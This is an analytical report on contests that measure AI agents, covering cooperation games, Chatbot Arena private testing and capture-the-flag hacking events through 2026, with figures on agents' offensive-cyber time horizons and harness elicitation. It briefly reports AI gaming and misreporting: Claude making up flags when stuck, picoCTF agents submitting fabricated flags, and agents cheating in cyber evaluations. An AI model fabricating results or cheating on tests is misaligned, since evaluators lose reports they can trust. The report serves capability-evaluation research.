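Entrants had some idea of what the final test would be like. They had already received scores from 12 of the 51 scenarios, and *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* says the hidden scenarios came from the same distribution as the public ones.

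The organisers ranked teams by the average points their agents earned, on a scale where 1 was the score of the organisers' best baseline program. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1. The winning team wrote separate rules for each game and refined them by watching how its agents did, without training the agents.

In one game, players claim walls and can eliminate each other. The winner's agents started the game with a fixed sequence of moves. If a neighbour didn't make the same moves, they treated it as one of the organisers' bots and attacked it when they could. The University of Southampton's team had used a similar recognition signal to win the 2004 prisoner's dilemma contest.

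The leading agents generalised in the sense that they scored well against bots they had never met. But Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores tended to leave the other players badly off, especially if the teams had written their agents' rules by hand. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and very badly in others. The organisers concluded that entrants had overfitted too much despite the hidden tests. In hindsight, they would have ranked the teams on each game separately, varied the final scenarios more and measured how the other players fared.

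*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model of the results. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that did not require cooperative abilities, and some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. These ability profiles are tentative, because the model predicted several entries' scores poorly and some abilities came up in only a few scenarios. But the winner's tactics alone show that hiding the test doesn't help much if the scoring rewards the wrong behavior.

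### The Concordia contest

Many of the same organisers ran a successor in 2024 with agents based on language models. It used Concordia, a text simulation in which each agent describes the action it will attempt and a game master determines what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts, and that 25 teams entered final agents.

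Every final agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams supplied only the harness. So the contest compared how well teams could elicit one model's abilities, which few other contests do.

For two months, teams could submit once a day and see their scores on public scenarios. The scenarios covered five kinds of situation, including merchants haggling over fruit, friends choosing a pub and workers deciding whether to strike. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 hidden scenarios with different times, places, partners and numbers of players. Some of the new partners were uncooperative.

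The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents were clearly better than the organisers' baseline agent. These five and the baseline then played each other in a final. The table gives each agent's rank, with its Elo rating in brackets. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other.

| Agent's team | Hidden scenarios | Final |
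|---|---|---|
| in2ai | 1st (1588) | 6th (1433) |
| fluffy | 2nd (1577) | 2nd (1538) |
| SSCT | 3rd (1566) | 4th (1476) |
| taehun | 4th (1564) | 1st (1561) |
| hgyun | 5th (1562) | 3rd (1533) |
| Organisers' baseline | 16th (1477) | 5th (1459) |

The agent that did best in the hidden scenarios came last in the final, below the baseline. It had led the eventual winner by only 24 Elo points, which implies beating it just 53% of the time. It may have been lucky, or its strategy may have worked better with the organisers' bots than with other teams' agents. The eventual winner ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th in the hidden scenarios, depending on how the organisers combined the results.

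Several entrants said their agents scored markedly higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues therefore warn that the low scores may reflect overfitting rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate. The hidden scenarios may also have been harder, and Gemma sometimes produced irrelevant text.

The scores are also weak evidence of Gemma's best possible performance. The rules capped how many times an agent could call the model at each step, and a harness built specifically for the hidden scenarios might have scored much higher.

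### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, calculates a score for each model from the votes. Users can ask anything, so developers have no fixed test to memorise. But developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one.

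*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

To see how much publishing only the best of several versions could raise a model's score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. In a simulation, publishing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points, though the paper's summary says about 100 points for only 10 versions.

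LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. LMArena estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fade as new users voted. It said that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

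Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its product. The two sides were also partly measuring different things. LMArena's 11 points come from identical copies, so they are pure luck, as in the example of the two firms. When the versions differ, a developer may also find one that users actually prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, argues that helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark. An evaluator who wants a model's best performance could agree, as long as the votes measure the ability being evaluated.

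Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain by training on Arena users' questions. They trained three versions of a small model, each with a different share of Arena data. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. Another language model judged the answers to these questions against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
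|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that ArenaHard does not represent the Arena because it is a fixed test without human votes, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two. Singh and colleagues interpret the lack of improvement on MMLU as a sign of overfitting, which is plausible, but a model could also get better at answering users' questions without learning more facts.

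### Visible and hidden scores on Kaggle

The main evidence that overfitting is often small comes from Kaggle. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared visible and hidden scores across many Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting, even though entrants could submit repeatedly. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that the two scores generally move together, though the gap is large in some competitions. Even the overfitted Higgs entry was one of the best in a very large field.

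Conditions have changed since 2019. In the older competitions, people mostly built predictive models, and Kaggle limited how often they could submit. An AI agent can now write and test variants continuously on whatever practice material is available. A language model may also have seen both the visible and the hidden tests in training, in which case both scores are too high and comparing them would not show it. Some agents also cheat, as AISI found in its cyber evaluations.

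The Kaggle comparison also detects only one kind of overfitting. If the visible and hidden tests come from the same source, a gap between the scores suggests that the entrant fitted particular examples. But an entrant who exploits a weakness common to both tests will do well on both. The Melting Pot winner did this, so its success is compatible with the Kaggle finding.

### When overfitting matters for danger

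In dangerous-capability evaluations, overfitting matters less if what an entry is fitted to also exists outside the contest. The Melting Pot winner relied on the rules of four specific games and on its agents recognising each other's opening moves, so its score would greatly overstate its ability to cooperate anywhere else.

A harness that can break into only one model of internet router would do badly in a contest with varied targets, and the organisers might call it overfitted. It would still be dangerous if millions of homes used that router.

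Attackers can often choose a target and study it in advance. The Concordia organisers deliberately kept entrants from doing this. That makes sense in a test of general skill, but the results could understate what an attacker would achieve against a familiar target. The exploitability measure used in poker instead assumes that the opponent knows the program's whole strategy.

Choosing the best of many attempts can be misleading on a leaderboard but informative in a hacking contest. When identical copies of a model get different scores on Chatbot Arena, the difference comes from which users and questions they happened to get, so the top copy is no better than the others. In a hacking contest, an attempt that succeeds by luck still shows that the system can succeed.

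In the example of the two firms, the copy that scored 59 actually solved 59 tasks. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the 20 copies together almost certainly solved all 100. The score of 59 therefore overestimates how many tasks a copy would solve with one attempt at each of 100 new tasks, but underestimates how many an attacker could solve with 20 attempts at each.

Organisers can test whether a method works beyond the tasks it was developed on by using tasks that no entrant has seen, such as the new puzzles in Palisade Research's 2025 hacking contests. If an entry scores lower on the new tasks, that score is the better guide to how it would do against unfamiliar targets. Its earlier successes, if genuine, are still evidence of what it can do to the original targets.

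## Palisade Research's hacking contests of 2025

In spring 2025 Palisade Research opened two hacking contests to outside AI teams. Palisade's *Help keep AI under human control* describes the group as a nonprofit that experiments on advanced AI systems and informs policymakers and the public about the results. A few months before the contests, its staff had reported a harness that greatly raised a published hacking score, and they wanted to see whether a crowd could do similar work. Two of its researchers, Petrov and Volkov, wrote up the contests and argue from them that open competitions could complement in-house elicitation.

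### AI vs. Humans

The first contest, AI vs. Humans, ran online for 48 hours from 14 to 16 March 2025. Palisade organised it with Hack The Box, a company that runs a training platform for hackers. Teams could attempt 20 puzzles in any order and competed for a prize pool of $7,500. The puzzles covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Teams could solve every puzzle on their own computers, which suited AI agents that couldn't connect to other machines.

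The field was not elite. CTFtime (2025), a site that lists hacking contests and ranks teams, listed the difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium" and the event's rating weight as zero. Winning therefore did not improve a team's world ranking, and the best teams had little reason to enter.

Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles and a sixth solved 18, but Petrov and Volkov count seven agents, four of which solved 19. No agent solved the last puzzle. Of roughly 150 active human teams, 19 solved all 20, and a team of two people came second overall.

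The highest-placed agent was CAI, built by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) say in *CAI* that the agent was sixth overall when they switched it off after three hours. It finished 20th, directly behind the 19 human teams with perfect scores. Speed decided the order among teams with equal points, and CAI won the $750 prize for the best AI because it got its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team did.

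Twentieth place sounds better or worse depending on which teams you count:

- Hack The Box had 403 registered teams, and 20/403 is 5.0%, so CAI was in the top 5%.
- About 150 human teams and 8 AI teams took an active part. 20/158 is 12.7%, so CAI was in the top 13%.

About 245 registered teams solved no puzzles, and many may never have opened one. Finishing ahead of a team that didn't play isn't evidence of skill, so the second figure is the better measure.

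The entrants' own counts differ slightly. Anthropic, which entered its model Claude, counts 161 teams. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues' *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 163 teams and a final rank of 21st for their own system, CAI. The entrants may have defined an active team slightly differently. The discrepancy hardly matters here, since 21/163 is also 13%.

### Cyber Apocalypse

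The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much bigger. It is a public Hack The Box event, and Palisade added a track for AI teams. The event drew 18,369 people in 8,129 teams. It had 62 puzzles in 11 categories, and some puzzles had more than one flag, for a total of 77 flags.

Four agents entered, and CAI again did best, solving 20 puzzles and capturing 30 flags. It did all of this in the first three hours and ranked 22nd at that point. Its makers then stopped it again, with 69 of the contest's 72 hours left by their count, and it fell to 859th as other teams kept playing. That rank is in the top 10.6% of all registered teams. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* puts it in the top 21% of active teams, which implies that about 4,100 teams were active.

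CAI was doing better while it ran than its final rank suggests, but it would probably have finished below its three-hour rank, because agents tended to start fast and then get stuck. The results can't show how many more puzzles it would have solved in another 69 hours.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see a clear improvement between the two contests, from 19 flags in three hours to 30, after some changes to their harness. But counted in puzzles, the rise was only from 19 to 20. CAI may well have improved, since the second set was harder, but the flag count makes the improvement look larger than it was.

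Palisade also ran its own agents at Cyber Apocalypse, but they couldn't connect to outside machines. About two thirds of the puzzles required such a connection, which left only about 20 that the agents could solve. Failures on the rest would count as spurious under METR's elicitation guidelines. An outside entrant showed more AI capability than Palisade's agents did, but much of its advantage may have come from having a working connection.

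### The one-hour time horizon

Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate that the agents had a time horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate.

They followed a method that METR had developed for software tasks. You record how long each puzzle takes skilled people and whether the AI solved it, then fit a curve to the results. A common form is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the AI's chance of solving a puzzle that takes people time t, β sets how steeply that chance falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2.

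According to The Decoder, the fitted curve crosses a 50% success rate at puzzles that take people about 1.3 hours. If β were 1, the agents would have an 80% chance of solving puzzles that take people about 20 minutes and a 20% chance of solving those that take a little over five hours. AISI usually reports horizons at an 80% success rate, so its figures and Palisade's aren't directly comparable.

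The estimate also depends on which teams' solving times are used. In their summary, Petrov and Volkov refer to an hour's effort by a median participant, but the 78 minutes come from the median time of the top 1% of teams, about 80 of them. If ordinary teams took three times as long on every puzzle, using their times would raise the horizon to 234 minutes, even though the agents had solved the same puzzles.

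In practice the spread between teams can be wider than that. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives the times for a cryptography puzzle from a later contest. The fastest human team solved it in 25 minutes, and the median time among the human teams that solved it was 5 hours 52 minutes. GPT-5 Pro took 35 minutes, which was slower than the fastest team but ten times as fast as the median.

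Contest times are also a poor measure of working time. The human times for that puzzle run from the moment the organisers published it, so they include any hours that a team spent asleep or on other puzzles. This distortion was extreme when CAI's makers compared their agent with the first person to solve each of 18 puzzles on Hack The Box. CAI needed 42 minutes in total and the people needed nearly ten days, which makes CAI 346 times as fast. But three "very easy" puzzles account for 95% of the human total. One of them went unsolved for almost five days, presumably because hardly anyone was trying. On the median puzzle, CAI was between four and five times as fast.

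Other features of Cyber Apocalypse lower the estimate. CAI ran for three hours, and some agents couldn't reach the machines they needed, so some of the failures counted in the curve may have had nothing to do with difficulty.

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five existing sets of hacking tasks and got a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Palisade's figure is 13 times as long. Elicitation may explain part of the difference, because Peters acknowledges in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) that each model got only one attempt at a task, whereas contest entrants could retry and had built harnesses for the purpose. But Peters also used different tasks and mostly estimated the human times instead of measuring them, and either of these could account for a good part of the difference.

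Both numbers are now out of date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a figure of about three hours for two models from early 2026, measured against professionals.

### How much the crowd contributed

To set the difficulty of AI vs. Humans, Petrov and Volkov tried the puzzles on an older agent of their own. It solved 14 of the 20. The contest's best agents solved 19, which looks like just the sort of gap that a crowd is supposed to close. It looks less so once you see who ran those agents:

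| Agent | Who ran it | Preparation | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics | About 500 hours | 19 |
| Imperturbable | An outside entrant | 17 hours | 19 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | Used as supplied | 19 |
| Claude | Anthropic | A script and some basic tools | 19 |
| Older agent | Palisade, before the contest | | 14 |

Palisade entered an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic sells to the public, and it solved as many puzzles as any outsider's agent. Anthropic's own staff produced the company's entry. Two of these four entries were therefore effectively in-house, and Palisade could have learned without inviting anyone that AI could solve 19 of the puzzles.

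The contest usefully showed that Palisade's point of comparison was out of date, and Palisade might not have tried Claude Code on these puzzles without the contest. But it could have fixed the problem by rerunning the test with a current product, which is much easier than recruiting a crowd.

The preparation times are just as hard to reconcile with the crowdsourcing argument. Alias Robotics spent about 500 hours building its system, while Imperturbable got the same score after spending 17 hours tuning prompts for Claude Code and for EnIGMA, an existing hacking agent. The test probably could not separate the best systems, because every good agent solved the same 19 puzzles and failed the same one, so the only measurable advantage of a better harness was speed. A less likely explanation is that the extra elicitation work made almost no difference.

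Hack The Box guesses that the agents may have failed to solve the last puzzle because they needed to inspect a program while it was running, or because the program's makers had scrambled it too thoroughly. The company hasn't confirmed either explanation. The puzzle was hard for people too, and only about 14% of the active human teams solved it.

Teams that had worked separately solved the same 19 puzzles, so the score can't be the result of one harness or one lucky run. Petrov and Volkov wanted results that depend less on a single team's assumptions, and the contest achieved that aim.

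Recruitment was less successful, as none of the nine invited startups took part. This may be because a company that sells a hacking agent could lose more from a poor public ranking than it could gain from a good one.

### Anthropic's seven contests

AI vs. Humans was only one of the contests that Anthropic entered that year. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) lists seven, most of them designed for people:

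| 2025 | Competition | Claude's rank | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Collegiate defence contest, qualifier | 10th of 28 | |
| March | PicoCTF | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| March | AI vs. Humans | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| March | Collegiate defence contest, regional final | 6th of 9 | |
| April | PlaidCTF | | None |
| April | DEF CON qualifier | | None |
| June | Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

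PicoCTF is for school and college students. Claude ranked in the top 3% of registered teams there, and in the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one puzzle. PlaidCTF and the qualifier for the contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, attract some of the best teams in the world. In the two defence contests, student teams protect a network while the organisers attack it.

Anthropic says that Claude often placed in the top 25%. It did so in three of the seven.

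Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that the project began in a hotel room, where Keane Lucas, a researcher at Anthropic, noticed that PicoCTF had started and pasted the first puzzle into Claude's ordinary chat window. Claude solved it after Lucas downloaded a tool it needed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's most advanced available model at the time.

Anthropic gives five reasons for entering contests:

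- They provide a comparison with people of many skill levels, from school pupils to professionals.
- They last for days, so a model has to cope with more information than it can hold at once.
- The deadline leaves no time to retrain the model, which makes the result an honest snapshot, and it pushes the staff to get the most out of what they have.
- In the defence contests, human attackers adapt to what the model does.
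- The puzzles are new, so the model can't have seen the answers in training.

Only the third reason concerns elicitation, and it also counts against contests, because a hurried team will leave some good ideas untried. The other reasons favor using a contest's puzzles and human competitors, and a developer can get both by entering its own model, without a crowd of outside AI teams.

The results contain evidence about elicitation, much of it from mistakes. At PicoCTF, Claude's score rose most slowly while a researcher copied puzzles into the chat window by hand. It rose much faster once Claude could use Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with security tools. In the first defence contest, the researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands, but they had a better one by the second contest.

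At AI vs. Humans, the researcher in charge was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Speed broke ties, so Anthropic calculates that starting on time would have moved Claude from 30th to 22nd, and from fourth to first among the AI teams. The order of the top AI teams is therefore very weak evidence of which had the better system.

Some failures were harder to foresee. One server in the regional defence contest showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text characters. The animation filled Claude's memory, so the harness summarised the contents and passed the summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which lost the goal of logging in. A person would have stopped the animation by pressing two keys. During the qualifier, Claude drifted into writing philosophical notes about the nature of security instead of defending anything. At PlaidCTF, it made up flags when it was stuck, according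 to Lucas (2025) in *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*.

An evaluator who used only tidy in-house tasks might never have discovered the aquarium problem. Problems like this are a good reason to test models in environments that other people have built. They also mean that Claude's results in the defence contests are loose lower bounds on its ability. But the comparison with people favoured Claude in some ways, because the attackers went easier on it in the qualifier and it did not have to protect physical equipment, such as security cameras, in the final.

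Results differed more between contests than between harnesses. Claude solved 95% of the puzzles at AI vs. Humans in the middle of March and none at PlaidCTF in early April. About 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so a zero there doesn't distinguish a beginner from a fairly good hacker. A contest can be too hard to measure a model's ability, just as AI vs. Humans was too easy.

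The Airbnb contest is the most informative because it was between the two. Claude solved 13 puzzles in the first hour and reached fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th. This fits AISI's finding that models from before November 2025 usually gained little from a larger token budget.

### A newer model and a plain prompt

Palisade then entered contests itself. Reworr and colleagues picked three events from summer and autumn 2025 and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5. They either pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT with a short instruction to act as a professional player and write a full solution, or used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They built no special harness. When ChatGPT made a mistake, they showed it the error message, and it corrected the solution.

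| Contest | GPT-5's rank among active teams | Share | CTFtime weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF, qualifier | 25th of 368 | Top 7% | 96.29 |
| CorCTF | 49th of 474 | Top 10% | 82.00 |
| snakeCTF, qualifier | 43rd of 518 | Top 8% | 36.65 |

These events were far more serious than AI vs. Humans, which had a weight of zero. At the ASIS qualifier, GPT-5 finished between teams ranked third and seventh in the world, and it spent a third of the contest in the top three. This result may overstate its ability relative to those teams, because a strong team in a qualifying round only needs to qualify. GPT-5 also solved only ten puzzles across all three events. However, the three puzzles that the researchers describe in detail were all hard, and each of the two with published figures was solved by fewer than 10% of human teams.

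Half a year earlier, Claude had solved nothing at PlaidCTF. The comparison is rough because the events and companies differ, but a newer model with a one-paragraph prompt apparently achieved more than an older one could have with hundreds of hours of harness-building. It also did so without any outside AI teams. The contests gave Palisade unpublished puzzles and several hundred human teams to compare with, the same things Anthropic had wanted.

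### Elicitation bounties

Based on their two contests, Petrov and Volkov propose that evaluators offer elicitation bounties, which are prizes for the outside teams that get the best performance out of AI systems on a set of tasks. They recommend these bounties, alongside in-house work, as a quick and affordable way to keep up with what AI can do. Adding an AI track to a hacking contest that is already planned keeps the cost down because the puzzles and human competitors are already there.

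AI vs. Humans took a weekend and offered only $7,500 in prizes, whereas Palisade's own improvements to the InterCode harness had taken five weeks of staff time. But that sum excludes the organisers' work and nearly all of the entrants' labour. CAI's makers spent about 500 hours and received $750, or $1.50 an hour. They had other motives, since Alias Robotics sells subscriptions to a version of CAI and advertises its contest results. An organiser who wants 500 hours of work from people with nothing to sell will have to pay much more.

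*AI Safety Bounties*, an earlier report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggests that a third party define thresholds of dangerous capability and reward anyone who shows that a system crosses one. A well-resourced trial might cost up to $500,000. Palisade's contest instead paid by rank, so the prize for the best AI went to the team that was half an hour faster at solving the same 19 puzzles. Under a threshold scheme, the faster time would have earned nothing, and the money could have gone to someone who found a way to solve the twentieth puzzle.

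The report also expects less from bounties than Palisade does. It lists "a small number of novel insights" among the likely benefits and treats bounties as a backup to expert testing. It estimates that ordinary bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 in prizes. At that rate $7,500 would bring in 150 people, and AI vs. Humans attracted about 150 active human teams. It attracted only eight AI teams, and at least two of those belonged to the organiser and to Anthropic. Entering an AI team requires a hacking agent, which few people have ready.

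Petrov and Volkov's evidence for the bounties is thin. They never compared an in-house team with outsiders using the same model, budget and puzzles. The closest comparison was at AI vs. Humans, where Palisade's Claude Code tied with the outside agents.

The puzzles also favoured AI. CAI had won 15 of 18 single puzzles, but when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried it on Hack The Box's practice machines, where the player has to break into a whole computer in several steps, it beat the fastest person on only 1 of 11. The researchers have since argued that contests made up of separate puzzles mostly reward speed and reveal little about how an agent would fare against defenders who respond. They make money from CAI, but their argument is easier to believe because they are playing down their own victories.

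It is also unclear how much the agents did on their own. CAI's makers describe it as mostly autonomous, with a little human supervision. Some human help is acceptable when testing what criminals could do with AI, because criminals would help too. But if the concern is a system that acts without anyone's guidance, even a few hints from an expert could inflate the score, and a scoreboard doesn't record hints.

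Nearly everyone who has published an account of these contests had an interest in the results. Hack The Box sells training and presents the event as proof that its platform is a good place to test AI. Anthropic sells Claude. Palisade campaigns about the dangers of AI and uses its research to ask for donations, so an alarming result helps it, whereas a developer about to launch a model has the opposite incentive. The flags are hard to fake, and the accounts mostly agree on who solved what. The interests show more in the choice of headline, such as the top 5% instead of the top 13%.

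Several teams find more than one team would only if they try different things. Palisade ran Claude Code, Imperturbable used an adapted version of it, and Anthropic ran Claude with its own tools. At about the same time, CAI's makers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their exercises on Hack The Box's platform because they had found it worked best. At least three of the four entries in the table above therefore relied wholly or partly on one company's models, and all four failed on the same puzzle.

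## Public hacking contests once AI agents became common

In March 2025, Hack The Box could rank eight AI teams alongside about 150 human teams and use the human results as a baseline. A year later, many human teams were running agents of their own, so it was harder to use contest rankings to compare AI with humans.

At NeuroGrid in November 2025, Hack The Box tried to separate AI-assisted teams from human-only teams and gave both the same 36 puzzles. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5%, the ratio was only 1.69, though the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast. Only one team, a human-only team, solved all 36 puzzles, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

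The 3.2 ratio probably depends partly on who entered. People with an agent ready for a contest are likely to be keen, while a human-only field includes many who try one puzzle and leave. The perfect human score also looks exceptional. If the ratios compare the average number of puzzles solved, the top AI-assisted teams averaged at most 32, so the top human teams averaged at most 32/1.69, or about 19.

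Hack The Box's next big contest, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, let agents play alongside people. Teams registered 93 agent accounts, of which 46 were active. Of the 54 teams with an agent account, 17 finished in the top 25, 16 finished between 26th and 100th, and 21 finished lower. Hack The Box explains the high placings by saying that the strongest teams had already made AI part of how they worked, and doesn't claim that the agents put those teams at the top.

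The agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags, which seems too few to explain much of the result. But AI's real share could be far larger, because anyone who submits a chatbot's answer from their own account counts as human.

The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours two years earlier. Fifteen teams solved every puzzle, up from two in 2024 and three in 2025. Hack The Box warns that the puzzles, the entrants, their preparation and their tools all changed over those years, and that it can't separate the effects of these changes using its data.

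### When everyone at the top has full marks

Carnegie Mellon University has a longer record from picoCTF, the contest for school and college students in which Claude came 297th in 2025. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, compared six years of results and found a sudden break:

| picoCTF | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 81% | 100% |
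| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,500 | 0 |
| Median time until the first team solved a hard puzzle | About 40 minutes | 5 minutes |

Kearns and colleagues can't see what software contestants use at home, so they infer that AI was the main cause by ruling out other explanations. They say the puzzles were as hard as before. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened.

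Their argument that more talented newcomers don't explain the results is weaker. They note that newcomers did much better than in earlier years, while returning players improved their relative positions less often. But an influx of talented newcomers would have the same effect, since it would push returning players down the rankings. AI is still the most likely explanation, because talent alone would hardly make the first solves eight times as fast in one year.

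Some picoCTF entrants had clearly lost track of what their agents were doing. The agents found made-up flags on websites and submitted them as answers, and the entrants contacted the organisers to say they hadn't meant to cheat.

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 16 teams solved every puzzle in the 2026 contest at BSides San Francisco, a security conference, and that the top ten had fully automated the work. In 2025, only one team came close to a full score. The article's author, who came fifth that year playing alone, estimates that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

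The winners ran several models at once, used another model to pass useful discoveries between them, and published their code. An evaluator can learn from a harness like that even if the contest was too easy to show how much the harness improved on simpler ones.

### Four contests with identifiable agents

A few contests made it clear which entries were agents, so their results are easier to interpret:

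| Contest | Agent entry | Opponents | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State University, November 2025 | One agent | Student teams | 1st |
| Campus contest studied by Tang and colleagues | Best of 12 setups | 95 participants | Would have been 2nd |
| US collegiate defence final, April 2026 | Up to 32 agents | 10 regional champions | 7th of 11 |
| Codegate final, July 2026 | One agent | 20 finalist teams | 18th |

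The agents placed lower against stronger opponents, though the models and the tasks also differed.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, provide the best evidence about elicitation. They held a 24-hour contest with 17 new puzzles and ran agents on the same puzzles for a separate scoreboard. They combined four harnesses with three Claude models and gave each combination up to three attempts per puzzle. These are the numbers of puzzles solved:

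| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU's research agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench's research agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 puzzles, depending on the harness. An evaluator who used only the Cybench agent would have missed most of what the model could do. But Claude Code, a general programming tool that anyone could buy, came within one puzzle of the commercial agent, which had been among the top performers at NeuroGrid. Claude Code had also done as well as the outsiders' systems at Palisade's 2025 contest. With the weakest model, Haiku 3.5, even the good harnesses solved only three puzzles.

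The commercial agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams, and it cost about $95 to run. Its developers then gave it occasional help on the five puzzles it had failed. It solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place.

The Florida State winner also used Sonnet 4.5. Its makers report in *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) that it scored 215 points, against 205 and 200 for the next two teams. They call this a demonstration of feasibility, since it was one contest with a small margin, and the agent was inconsistent. In their own tests, repeated runs with the same setup had different outcomes on 5 of 15 puzzles.

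Those tests also measured whether written guidance improved the agent's performance. The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts when given 55 lines describing its tools, and in 39 when given 4,147 lines that included lessons from earlier work and step-by-step templates. Three of the four extra successes came from one puzzle. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real benefit.

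### Against stronger opponents

In 2026 Anthropic returned to the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend a network, and entered a team of Claude agents in the final. The agents worked with little human help. They finished seventh of 11, against ten student teams, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Claude had come sixth of nine in a regional final a year earlier, but the 2026 result is better than its rank suggests because every student team in the final had won its region.

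Two members of the attacking team, who relied heavily on Claude Code, attacked the agents, while their colleagues attacked the students. If those two were better or worse than their colleagues, or had more time for their one target, the ranking would partly reflect that. Each student team also had eight members, compared with up to 32 agents.

Codegate, held in Seoul, drew 3,333 people from 88 countries to its 2026 qualifiers. The university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum built an agent that competed in the finals as a guest, ineligible for prizes. It came 18th in the general division and second in the under-19 division, according to the ZDNet Korea report *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026). Eighteenth is near the bottom of the final, but the 20 human teams there were the best of a very large field.

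The agent seems to have started well, as agents had in the 2025 contests. It was in seventh place on the first day, with the rankings changing constantly, according to the headline of 김's report (2026), *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*.

Even this contest probably did not pit AI against unaided people. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, concludes that the agent still could not match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. But according to the article's subheading, teams won because of how they combined several AI models. If so, the people who beat the agent were also using AI agents.

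### "Pay-to-win"

*The CTF scene is dead* (May 2026), by a player who had competed in top international teams, argues that open online contests no longer measure human skill. It calls them "pay-to-win" because teams that can afford more tokens solve the challenges faster. According to the essay, rules against AI don't help because people ignore them and organisers can't enforce them online. Puzzles designed to defeat AI are also unpopular, it says, because they tend to involve guesswork or needless complication.

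The essay also answers several defences of the format:

- Beginners can still learn from the puzzles. The author replies that contests also let beginners measure their progress and work their way up to better teams, and that automated teams have taken this away. Training platforms now suit beginners better.
- AI can't solve the hardest finals. The author replies that players reach those finals through easier qualifying rounds, which agents can win.
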